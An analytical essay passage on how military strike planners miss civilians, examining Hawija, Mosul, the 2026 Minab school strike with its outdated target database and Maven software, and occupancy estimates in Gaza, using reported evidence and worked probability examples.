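Most of the civilians died next door, in a garage and some huts. The commission called the intelligence about these structures "incomplete, unfocused and inconsistent". The Israel Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service, had spent a long time learning about Shehadeh but had only a few days to study the buildings around him. The gap was also partly deliberate, because the planners feared that collecting more information would expose the operation and risk losing the target.

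The officials did have fragments of information about the neighbours. Part of the failure was in how the agencies passed these on and how little the decision-makers understood the resulting uncertainty. The commission therefore recommended clear procedures for sharing what was known and "for highlighting information which is incomplete". It also wanted ministers to be told when senior officials seriously disagreed. The deputy director of the security agency and the deputy chief of staff had both voiced objections or reservations about the plan.

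Some of the inquiry's findings are more credible than others. Friedman's *Deaths in 2002 Shehadeh killing came from faulty intel* reports that the commission's members were a reserve general, a former security service agent and a retired Supreme Court judge, and that Yesh Gvul, the activist group that had gone to court over the strike, called the report a whitewash. The commission heard senior officials, but representatives of the victims refused to appear. Its conclusion that nobody was indifferent to civilian lives rests largely on the testimony of the people under investigation. Its conclusion about the garage and huts is easier to believe because it embarrassed those same people.

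### The hostages, January 2015

In January 2015 an American drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed two hostages. Warren Weinstein was an American aid contractor captured in 2011, and Giovanni Lo Porto was an Italian aid worker captured in 2012. President Barack Obama announced their deaths that April and said that the government had conducted hundreds of hours of surveillance and had believed no civilians were present.

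The New York Times reported that the first sign of a mistake came after the strike, when analysts who had expected four bodies saw people take six from the rubble. Nobody could have identified the other two from the air, but the count showed that the estimate had been wrong.

Captors have good reason to keep hostages indoors, so more hours of film add almost nothing. If, to use an invented figure, one such compound in 100 holds a hostage whom no camera will ever show, the chance remains 1 percent however long the filming lasts. For a single strike, a commander might reasonably call that near certainty that no hostage is present, but over 50 such strikes the chance of hitting at least one hostage would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent.

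The film could show that the men who came and went were behaving like al-Qaeda members. To learn about anyone else in the compound, the analysts would have needed a source inside, an intercepted conversation, or perhaps a sign such as the amount of food going in.

### Hawija, June 2015

The Dutch strike on Hawija, in northern Iraq, has the fullest public record of the four. Two minutes after midnight on 3 June 2015, F-16s bombed a group of warehouses where Islamic State was building car bombs. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed or damaged many buildings. The Dutch government says at least 70 civilians died. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, interviewed over 100 survivors with Utrecht University and an Iraqi group. Its *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents* puts the civilian death toll at 85 or more.

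A commission of inquiry under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, spent more than four years on the case. Its report, Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), traces the surveillance back to December 2014, when the coalition located the site. From March 2015 a team at Langley air base in Virginia watched it more closely. American investigators had written that analysts saw activity inside the site's outline only three times in 13 scans between December and April. The commission could not find out how many minutes or hours of observation there had been, or whether anyone had studied civilian life in the streets around the warehouses.

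The area appeared on the images as an "industrial zone". Two Dutch officers with authority to refuse missions on national grounds remembered it as industrial, not residential, with a greater risk to civilians by day than by night. According to the commission, an industrial zone in Iraq does not empty in the evening as a business park does. Hawija's had small shops, workshops, car dealers and grain stores, and the families of owners and employees lived among them.

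Displaced people had moved in as well. Families from other provinces fleeing Islamic State came to Hawija hoping to reach Kirkuk, which the Iraqi government held, and many got stuck. When the houses filled up, they settled in schools, warehouses, factories and shops, including in the industrial zone, the best place from which to travel on. The International Organization for Migration was reporting on displaced people there in February 2015, four months before the attack. The commission did not look into whether the organisation had told the coalition directly.

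The planners' estimate left all of these people out. Their first plan used five 500-pound bombs, and the commission infers that this was rated "CDE 5 High". The coalition's cutoff at the time was zero expected civilian casualties, so the planners switched to one 500-pound bomb and five smaller ones. They now expected one civilian casualty by day (the guard at the site) and none at night, so only a night attack stayed within the cutoff.

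Neighbouring commercial buildings stood 12 to 15 metres from the target, well inside the collateral hazard area. If the analysts applied the usual casualty formula, they could get an estimate of zero only by assuming that nobody was in those buildings at night. A daytime total of one guard would mean that they assumed the buildings were also empty during working hours, which is odd for a district of shops and workshops. The commission found few records of the calculation, so the analysts' figures remain unknown. The target's sheet at a planning meeting on 29 May listed "Warehouses east and west of the target facility" under collateral concerns, without mentioning any people in them.

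The US method leaves out secondary explosions, which did most of the damage here, so the estimate would have been inaccurate even if planners had known about the families. But the cutoff was zero, so one expected casualty in the workshop next door would have sent the plan back or up to a higher authority. An accurate occupancy figure for even one building might have stopped or changed the attack.

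Before approving the target, the CIA warned of "the potential for collateral damage based on the adjacent residential neighbourhood". Two residential districts lay 150 to 250 metres away. In September 2014 the Dutch chief of defence, Tom Middendorp, had told members of parliament that civilians in Afghanistan had sometimes been present without his forces being able to observe them. He also described the pilot as a last check who could break off the attack if there were signs of civilians near the target. A pilot in an F-16 at midnight could see people in the street but would hardly have been able to see a family asleep in a grain store.

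According to PAX, the commission concluded that the Netherlands should and could have known that the area was populated and that many displaced people were there. NL Times reports that the commission also found that Dutch forces relied heavily on American intelligence that proved incomplete and inaccurate. The evidence for "could have known" is strong because the information about displaced people was public. However, finding it would have required someone assigned to look for it, and the planners were focused on car bombs.

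### Mosul, March 2017

On 17 March 2017, Iraqi troops fighting in the al-Jadida district of west Mosul asked for an air strike on two Islamic State snipers in the upper part of a building. An American aircraft dropped one 500-pound guided bomb, which the planners had chosen to confine the damage to the top of the building. The building collapsed. According to the US military's investigation, 101 civilians sheltering inside died, as did four in a neighbouring building.

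The investigators found that neither the coalition nor the Iraqi troops had known about the people on the lower floors. Cloud had kept aircraft from watching the area for two days before the strike, so they could not have seen families arriving. The families had gathered in the building because it seemed sturdier than their own homes. The investigators also concluded that explosives placed inside by Islamic State, not the bomb, had brought the building down. Some residents disputed this.

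Whichever account of the collapse is right, a short look before the attack could not have made up for the two missed days. Once the families were inside, only the snipers were visible from above. An analyst with a record of the past week, with the cloudy days marked as unobserved, would at least have had a reason to ask the Iraqi troops where the residents of the surrounding houses had gone.

Insecurity displaced many people in Syria several times, according to *Opportunities to strengthen military policies and practices to reduce civilian harm* (Lane and Shiotani, 2019), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute. A record of where they first took shelter would soon have been wrong too.

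### Mistaken for fighters or not seen at all

The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on collateral damage estimates lists five questions to answer before any attack. The first is whether someone has positively identified the target. A footnote to this question, on page E-8, blames misidentification for most incidents of collateral damage. It cites "operational feedback" but gives no figures, sample or period. The footnote may well be a fair summary of what officers had reported, but it works as a warning to identify targets carefully rather than as a statistic.

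Larry Lewis and Sarah Sewall led the US military's 2010 Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which covered Afghanistan. A 2013 joint study again treated misidentification as a leading cause of civilian casualties.

The files from the air war in Iraq and Syria show a different pattern. In December 2021 the New York Times published Azmat Khan's review of these files, which she compared with what she found at over 100 casualty sites. She later analysed the files with Hathaway. The table compares the resulting shares with CNA's figure for Afghanistan.

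| Evidence | Unit counted | Civilians taken for fighters | Civilians not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNA, Afghanistan | Incidents | About half | Counted within collateral damage |
| Military's files, Iraq and Syria | Cases | 4% | About a fifth |
| Sites visited by the Times | Cases | 17% | 37% |
| Sites visited by the Times | Deaths and injuries | Nearly a third | Nearly three-quarters |

The two casualty shares in the last row add up to more than 100 percent, so some strikes probably count under both headings. The Kabul strike would count under both, because the cell mistook Ahmadi for a bomber and also missed the children.

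The Joint Chiefs' "most" and the Times's figures point in different directions partly because the Joint Chiefs' footnote is about incidents and the Times counted casualties, so both could be right. Suppose that forces mistake civilians for fighters in six strikes, killing two people each time, and fail to detect civilians in buildings in four strikes, killing nine each time. Misidentification then causes 60 percent of the incidents but only 12 of the 48 deaths, or 25 percent.

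The kind of fighting matters too. In Afghanistan, ground troops often had to decide quickly whether a man with a shovel or a car at a checkpoint was a threat. In Mosul and Raqqa, aircraft bombed buildings in crowded cities. The Joint Chiefs signed their instruction in December 2015, before either battle, and say it draws on lessons from Iraq after 2003, Afghanistan, Libya and the early campaign against Islamic State.

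If planners bomb a family home in the belief that it is a headquarters, one assessor may call this misidentification of the building and another a failure to detect the family. Khan and the journalist Anand Gopal met this problem in the ground survey they published in the New York Times Magazine in 2017. They tried to visit the site of every air strike in three areas of northern Iraq, 103 strikes in all, and interviewed residents. In about half of the strikes that had killed civilians, they could find no Islamic State target nearby. Many of these strikes seem to have resulted from old or poor intelligence, which doesn't clearly belong in either category.

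The label affects the remedy. More cameras around a wrongly chosen house might reveal the children inside, which could stop the attack, but they would not correct the planners' mistake about the house.

### Deaths missing from the files

Official files can only contain the deaths that somebody recorded, and a person whom the sensors missed before the strike is harder to record after it. Let s be the true share of fatal strikes in which the civilians had gone undetected, and let the rest be cases of misidentification. Let u be the chance that the military records the deaths of undetected civilians, and m the chance that it records those of misidentified ones. The share of undetected cases in the files is then

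su ÷ [su + (1 − s)m]

Suppose 100 strikes killed civilians and s, the share that hit undetected people, is 0.5. If the military records 10 of the 50 strikes on undetected people and 30 of the 50 on misidentified people, undetected people account for 25 percent of the 40 recorded cases instead of 50 percent. Anyone who used those files to plan training or buy sensors would put most of the money into identification.

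The direction of this error depends on u being smaller than m, which is not certain. A misidentified man dies in view of the camera, but the assessor may still believe he was a fighter and record him as an enemy killed. In the Times's figures, undetected cases make up about 20 percent of the total in the files and 37 percent at the visited sites. The share of misidentified cases rises from 4 to 17 percent, a larger proportional increase. The files therefore understate the number of undetected civilians, but they may not understate their share relative to misidentified ones. The visited sites were also not a random sample, so the ratio of u to m is unknown.

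The total is much less in doubt. Khan and Gopal found that one in five of the strikes in their survey had killed a civilian. The coalition's figure at the time was about one in 157, which makes Khan and Gopal's rate some 31 times as high. Residents may have hidden the presence of fighters or described a fighter as a civilian, and the surveyed areas may have been worse than others. Such errors could explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of 31. RAND, an American research organisation that reviewed the Pentagon's procedures in 2022, found that the military in practice demanded stronger evidence of civilian casualties than its stated standard required.

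In Hawija, the military had plenty of evidence of destruction and still reported no civilian deaths. According to NL Times, the pilots saw the enormous explosion and suspected civilian casualties, but nobody made an official report at the time. A Dutch F-16 filmed the area the next morning. On 9 June 2015, the defence minister and senior officials watched a compilation that included some of this footage. On 23 June, the government told parliament that, as far as was known, Dutch air strikes in Iraq had caused no civilian casualties. The public learned of the Dutch role only in October 2019, from journalists.

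The commission reopened its inquiry in 2025, after the ministry found the original film. The ministry had previously said the film was overwritten, but the recordings had been in the mission's archives the whole time. According to a description quoted by Just Security, the film showed the industrial area "completely wiped out" and the housing around it badly damaged. In its addendum, the commission concluded that those who watched the compilation must have realised it was extremely unlikely that no civilians had died. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to parliament, accepts that the ministry should have served the commission better. It also cites a separate inquiry that found no sign that anyone had withheld the film on purpose.

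The film probably showed no bodies, or none that a viewer could count. A viewer who still believed the zone was empty at night could look at its ruins and see only damaged property. The assumption that led to an estimate of zero before the strike could also lead to a count of zero after it, unless the viewer asked who had been living there.

Some of the Dutch changes since then address official silence more than the counting of civilians. Under a 2020 agreement, the ministry must tell parliament within a week if it opens an internal inquiry into suspected civilian casualties, and it has done so for a 2016 Dutch strike in Mosul. It has also set up a contact point where people can report such casualties. A resident who knows who was in a house can therefore start an inquiry even when nobody in the armed forces saw anything, but only if they survived and found out whose aircraft it was.

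## Case investigation: the Minab school strike of 2026 and out-of-date target records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and planners relied on a military label that had been correct years earlier. The label used at Hawija, "industrial zone", had never described the area well. The Minab school had a website and its playground was visible in satellite images, so planners could have identified it without a better sensor.

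### The people in the school

The strike took place on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 and phoned parents to fetch their children early. One father had picked up his ten-year-old son ten minutes before he heard the explosions. Other parents died at the school. Even an accurate record of an ordinary school day would not have included these parents, because they were there as a result of the war.

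Airwars (2026) spent months matching names and family ties in public sources and identified 157 of the dead, 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. It puts the full toll at between 157 and 168, the higher figure being Iran's official count. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a dispatch from the Spanish news agency EFE, reports 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker.

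These counts are close, but they all depend on information from inside Iran. According to the Associated Press, the government restricts foreign reporters, and families feared punishment for speaking to them. The school taught boys and girls in separate rooms, but early reports called it a girls' school. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes a journalist, Banafsheh Zand, who doubted the toll and asked what 65 boys would be doing in a girls' school on a Saturday.

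### Who fired the missiles

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but there is strong evidence that it fired the missiles. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reports that the two allies had divided the country between them and that only the Americans were attacking naval targets in the south. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that Iran does not possess. President Donald Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no US official has offered evidence for this.

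In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, linked the damage to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives. In June, Trump said, "I don't think it was us." In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States.

The number of missiles is less certain. The fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on anonymous officials who took part. They said that two Tomahawks hit the building and its grounds, and that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American. *Minab hosts Women’s Day rally commemorating Shajareh Tayyebeh School victims* (Tehran Times) gives the Iranian position that there were three strikes, all deliberate.

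Al Jazeera's *Iran girls' school targeting likely 'deliberate'* (2026) made a similar argument in the first week, based on satellite images showing that the school had been separate from the base for at least ten years. The images are good evidence of what the attackers could have known but weaker evidence of intent, because a missile aimed from an old record would hit the school just as precisely. The UN mission accused the United States of an indiscriminate attack and of a failure to verify the target that "went beyond negligence". Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, reports that the mission also found possible crimes by Iran. The White House dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

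In March, Central Command put a general from outside the command in charge of its inquiry. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. By 27 November, nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still published nothing, although it had admitted the Kabul mistake in 19 days.

### How a building's category outlives its use

US intelligence agencies record foreign installations in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). Each entry gives a facility's location and category, such as naval base. The database also holds the no-strike list. Planners look for targets among the entries with a military category and check them against the list.

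When the Revolutionary Guard turned its building into a school, someone on the American side needed to take the building out of the military category and add it to the no-strike list. If nobody did either, the building would still come up as a target, and the no-strike check would find no match. The check can come back empty because planners searched the area and found no protected places, or because nobody recorded a protected place that was there.

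The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Los Angeles Times report, describes how such gaps persist. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is supposed to automate much of this work but is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. When reporters asked about the flaws and the delay, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both systems, did not address them directly and instead said its analysts' work was thorough.

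At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and recorded them in one of these separate databases. The table shows where information about the building was available before the attack, based on the Los Angeles Times account and Reuters findings relayed by Newser.

| Source of information | What it contained |
|---|---|
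| Target database | A Revolutionary Guard facility |
| Separate analysts' tool | The 2019 note about changes |
| Commercial satellite images | Dividing walls and new entrances by 2017; painted walls, a football pitch and play markings in 2018 |
| Public internet | Dozens of photographs of the pupils, and an entry in Iranian business listings |

A US official separately told the Associated Press about the analyst's discovery, so this part of the story does not rest on Bloomberg's sources alone. That official said the analyst had identified the building as a school, while Bloomberg's sources mentioned only remarks about modifications. If the note described only new walls and a gate, a colleague who found it would still have had to work out what they were for.

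The age of the imagery does not fully explain the error. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the walls, the pitch and the play markings were already there. Either nobody looked closely at that building or somebody looked and did not recognise a school. The 2015 rules for collateral damage estimates called for imagery no more than 90 days old, but the Pentagon has not disclosed whether its analysts made an estimate for Minab or, if they did, which imagery they used.

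The way analysts define a facility may also have mattered. The commentator dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, assumes that the database had a single entry for the whole naval compound, with several aim points, including one on the building that later became the school. Planners would then have copied these aim points into a contingency plan for war with Iran. This is a guess by someone outside the inquiry, but it would explain how the error could survive the repeated reviews that The Decoder says the building went through. A reviewer who checked whether the compound was still a naval base would have correctly answered yes and left the entry alone.

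An uncorrected building category also affects the casualty estimate, because the US formula counts people inside a purely military building as civilians only if they are known human shields. According to Newser, if analysts had known the building was a school, they would have had to take it off the target list and check again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the attack.

### The checks before launch

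Commanders can ask for target vetting, an optional separate review of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official, quoted in The Decoder's summary, called it unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included formal vetting.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists did not review the site. The Los Angeles Times reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. Their review had become routine but was never required, and planners had also decided not to involve them. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

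The cuts may have done more damage earlier on. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and is one of the few insiders to speak under his own name, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the no-strike lists, which people at the Pentagon already knew were out of date. But the school had opened more than a decade before the strike, so the list was also incomplete during years when the teams were growing.

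There may also have been a warning. Harici, a Turkish news site, reports that both MIDB and MARS flagged information as needing an update before use. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) repeats a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed such warnings. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so the claim needs support from a source with less at stake. If it is true, the reviewers had some sign of the record's age, though a warning that appears on most entries in an old database gives little reason to stop at any particular one.

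### What the software did

The best-documented facts about AI in this case concern its general use in the war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly described how the armed forces used the Maven Smart System, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven, a Palantir product that grew out of Project Maven, combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture, worked out which unit could best attack a target, and proposed weapons and angles of attack. Air Force Times reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ranked targets by importance inside Maven and drafted legal justifications.

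The evidence connecting Maven to the school strike comes from the unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg that the uncorrected entry was fed into Maven with other potential targets and that Maven recommended it for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work now took minutes. Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

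There is no public evidence that a program classified the building as military. The blogger msukhareva considers it plausible that an AI system misclassified the school from outdated data, but offers this as a personal opinion. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, investigators considered an AI-assisted tool for analysing imagery as a possible source of the error, and officials called it unlikely. An AI error is also not needed to explain the classification, because people had recorded the building as a military site long before.

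### A fast error or a human one

On one reading, software spread an old error faster than people could check it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a list has 1,000 military buildings, that one in a hundred passes to civilian use each year, and that nobody updates the list. After seven years, about 68 entries (1 − 0.99⁷, or 7 percent) are wrong. If a proper check takes two hours per entry, 50 analysts working ten-hour days need four days to check the whole list. If they have only one day, they can spend half an hour on each entry. Software that assembles the list in minutes doesn't shorten the check, so its speed helps only if commanders wait for the analysts.

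US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, and officials in the inquiry said the order for an overwhelming attack had left less time to finalise them. But these officials may have reasons to stress the order, the staff cuts and the software over their own colleagues' work. The slower reviews of earlier years had also missed the school.

On the other reading, people kept bad records and better software would have caught the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than analysts, and that even an internet search could have prevented the strike. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer, draws a similar conclusion about the cause in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), but warns that people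 may start to validate a machine's recommendations instead of challenging them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism.

This second reading better explains where the error came from, because the wrong category and the stranded note both predate the war. Its claim about better software is less well supported. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. That suggests such a check was feasible and had been missing. Nobody has published how many bad entries it misses. If it found nine in ten of the 68 in the example, about seven would remain with no flag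 for reviewers to see. The school was also an easy case because it had a website, whereas the displaced families in Hawija's workshops had no business listing.

Neither reading gives enough weight to the staff who thought Maven was checking the data. Palantir says this was not its job. If the officials are right, analysts relied on a second check that did not exist, which could happen whether the software was fast or slow and the records good or bad. This is the most specific charge against the use of AI at Minab, and it rests entirely on anonymous testimony. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and Zee News repeat it, but both summarise Bloomberg, so they add no independent support.

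The Minab strike shows that a target record can keep the wrong category for years and pass every check before an attack. Outsiders cannot learn from it how many of the other first-day targets had equally old entries, or how many errors analysts caught in time. The strike became famous because it killed more than a hundred children in a school whose history anyone could look up. The same error at a private house might have led to a disputed report of a few deaths and no search of the archives.

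The Pentagon's unpublished report could settle whether Central Command vetted the target, whether anyone saw and dismissed a warning, and whether the school was ever on the no-strike list. Cooper has promised members of Congress transparency, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not know how much of the report the public would see.

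## Testimony and reporting: how building occupancy was estimated in Gaza

Soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous, told journalists that Israeli officers used a formula to estimate how many people were in any house in Gaza they planned to bomb.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel started bombing Gaza the same day. On 13 October it ordered everyone in the north, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Many left, but others could not or would not go, and some families moved in with relatives nearby. Prewar lists of residents were soon of little use for estimating who was inside a building.

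### From a phone map to a house

According to Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation, 17 soldiers and officials described how officers routinely estimated occupancy when they had nothing better. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each sector from the signals that reached cell towers, then compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to work out what share of the residents remained. Officers typically assumed that the people in any one building had left at the same rate as their neighbours:

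Occupancy estimate = prewar residents of the building × share of the sector's residents thought to remain

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news website, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call had described the same calculation in April 2024. Their sources said that software estimated how many people had lived in a building before the war from its size and a list of its residents. If half the neighbourhood seemed to have left, the software counted a house of ten people as a house of five. The results were not always whole numbers.

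In +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty*, two intelligence sources said the method was still in use more than a year later. They said the army marked a neighbourhood "green" when it believed that 0 to 20 percent of the population remained. If it believed 80 percent had left, it counted a house of ten people as holding two.

Part of this account comes from the military itself rather than from anonymous sources, because in October 2023 it let the New York Times watch the phone map in use. According to Newser's summary of the newspaper's report, *Israel Is Tracking Those Fleeing Gaza* (2023), districts where most residents remained were white or red on the map and turned yellow and green as people left. A general explained that a brigade commander could see from the colours how many civilians were in the area, and so whether he could use his tanks and infantry.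 Another general, Udi Ben Muha, conceded to the Times that the system was not "100 percent perfect".

The generals were describing decisions about whole districts, for which a rough share may be good enough. The anonymous sources also described applying that share to a single house.

The colours also changed meaning. When The Washington Post visited the control room in Beersheba in December 2023, green marked zones where up to 75 percent of residents had fled, according to its article *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023). Blue zones, all in the south, held up to three times their normal population. An officer who remembered green from 2023 would have expected at least a quarter of the residents to be there, but by 2025 green could mean that nobody was.

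Human Rights Watch (2024) found further support in data that the military had posted, apparently by mistake, in the source code of its evacuation website. For each of 620 blocks, the data gave population figures, movements of civilians and the number of attacks so far. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used them, but they resemble what the sources described. If officers did start from such figures, they were multiplying population counts that were already out of date before anyone fled.

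The estimated share of people remaining was also biased downward. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and the territory's only power station then ran out of fuel. Because phone counts treat silent phones as departures, each blackout made neighbourhoods look emptier. The Israeli method did improve on the American density tables for workshops or homes, which do not change when people flee. But in a sector that had lost residents overall, it could only lower the estimate for a house, even if the family there had taken in relatives.

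### Why a correct average can mislead

Suppose the phone data are perfect. A sector contains 20 houses with ten residents each, and 80 percent of the people have left, so 40 of the 200 remain. The formula gives two people per house, which adds up to the correct total of 40.

But families tend to leave or stay together. If they did here, four houses hold ten people each and 16 are empty. The estimate is eight too low at each full house and two too high at each empty one, so the errors cancel out across the 20 houses (4 × 8 = 16 × 2).

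These errors would also cancel out over a bombing campaign that chose houses at random. But the military attacked many houses because it believed a wanted man was at home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that tracks phones and alerts operators when a person marked as a target enters a particular place, often reported to be the family home. If the man is at home, the house is not one of the 16 empty ones. The officer planning the strike gets an estimate of two people, but there are probably ten inside.

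The error grows as the neighbourhood empties. If the whole family has stayed, the true number is the estimate divided by the share of residents thought to remain. The estimate is therefore too low by a factor of two when half the neighbourhood's residents have left, and by a factor of 20 when 95 percent have. The table shows this for a house of ten people. Its last column gives the largest number of listed residents a building could have and still be estimated at or below a limit of ten civilians per strike.

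| Share thought to remain | Estimate for a house of ten | People there if the family stayed | Listed residents allowed by a limit of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 10 | 200 |

Kingsley reports that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, and that from 5 November officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. Halving the limit does not change which buildings pass if the estimated share of residents remaining also halves. A building with 50 listed residents passes a limit of 20 if an estimated 40 percent remain, and a limit of ten if an estimated 20 percent remain.

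The example depends on how families behaved. If each person had decided separately whether to leave, an average of 1.8 of the wanted man's nine relatives would have stayed with him, and the total of 2.8 people would have been close to the estimate of two. If a fighter had sent his family south and stayed behind alone, the estimate would have been too high. The reports do not say how common these arrangements were. The cases they describe involve families at home, but a strike that killed one man in an otherwise empty house is less likely to be included.

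An analyst could reduce the error by using the average for occupied houses, ten in this example, instead of the average for all houses. Phone totals for a sector are not enough to calculate the occupied-house average, because they are the same whether 40 people live in four houses or in 20. Somebody would have to watch a sample of houses and count the people in each.

### Closer checks, before and during the war

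In earlier Gaza campaigns, according to +972's sources, intelligence staff spent a lot of time verifying how many people were in a house, and the expected number of civilian deaths went into the target file. Kingsley likewise reports that extensive surveillance of a specific building was common. One source in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described a high-rise evacuation that took two to three hours, in which the military phoned residents, fired warning missiles and checked drone footage to see that people were leaving.

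Shaldan al-Najjar was a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas. When Israel targeted his home in Deir al-Balah in August 2014, it phoned two neighbours and then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, a one-ton bomb hit his siblings' house without warning while he was visiting. His brother told the Times that it killed Shaldan and 20 members of the extended family, the youngest a two-month-old boy.

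Warnings like those used in 2014 make an occupancy estimate less critical, because people who leave the building survive whether or not anyone counted them. After the order of 7 October made warning projectiles optional, officers rarely used them, so the estimate mattered more.

In the earlier campaigns, actual tolls were sometimes much higher than the limits officers had worked to, Kingsley notes, and +972 reports that 606 Palestinians died in attacks on family homes in the 2014 war. The reported procedures differ between the earlier and later campaigns, but nobody has published error rates for either.

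Better methods existed during the new war. Three officers told the Times that they sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to the conversations around him. Some also tried to trace the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said officers often lacked the time or resources for such work, especially when the target was a low-ranking militant early in the war.

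The pace explains some of this. By its own count, the military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, roughly four times the daily rate in 2014. An hour of phone tracing for each target would have occupied 43 analysts working ten-hour days. This estimate is crude because many targets were not homes and some traces took longer, but hundreds of intelligence officers were working on targets at the time. It seems the military could have made these checks for many more strikes, though it would have found new targets more slowly.

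Some estimates were also out of date by the time of the strike. Eight officers told the Times that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He was no longer there, and the strike killed two women. One of +972's sources described a similar case, in which officers determined that a man was home at 8 pm and aircraft bombed the house at 3 am. By then he had moved out with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

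In November and December 2023, air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians, but little or nothing changed for at least several weeks, according to internal military assessments cited by the Times. Two senior US military officials said that officers from the US Joint Special Operations Command had repeatedly questioned the model's accuracy from November onwards.

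### The Malaka house

The best-documented case is Israel's strike on a three-storey house in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City, on 16 November 2023. Sixteen members of the Malaka family lived there before the war. Two surviving brothers told the Times that dozens of relatives had since moved in, and that 52 people were on the two lower floors when the bomb fell. By their count, at least 42 died. They drew a family tree and supplied photographs of many of the people on it.

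The neighbourhood was largely empty by then, so Kingsley concludes that the formula would have estimated only a handful of people. This is an inference from the method, not a figure from the military's file. But the formula could not have come close to 52, because producing that estimate from 16 listed residents would have required the sector to hold more than three times its prewar population.

The military told the Times that it was trying to destroy a tunnel, so this error cannot have come from choosing a house because somebody was at home. The estimate would have been wrong because people had crowded together, which three officers said the model failed to consider.

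Closer phone tracking might have made things worse, because reception failed across Gaza several hours before the strike. An officer who tried to trace the prewar residents could have found no phones. The outage also delayed news of the deaths until 19 November. Hazem Malaka said most of the dead never entered the official count because their bodies stayed under the rubble and did not reach a hospital.

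### Khan Younis, the schools and other cases

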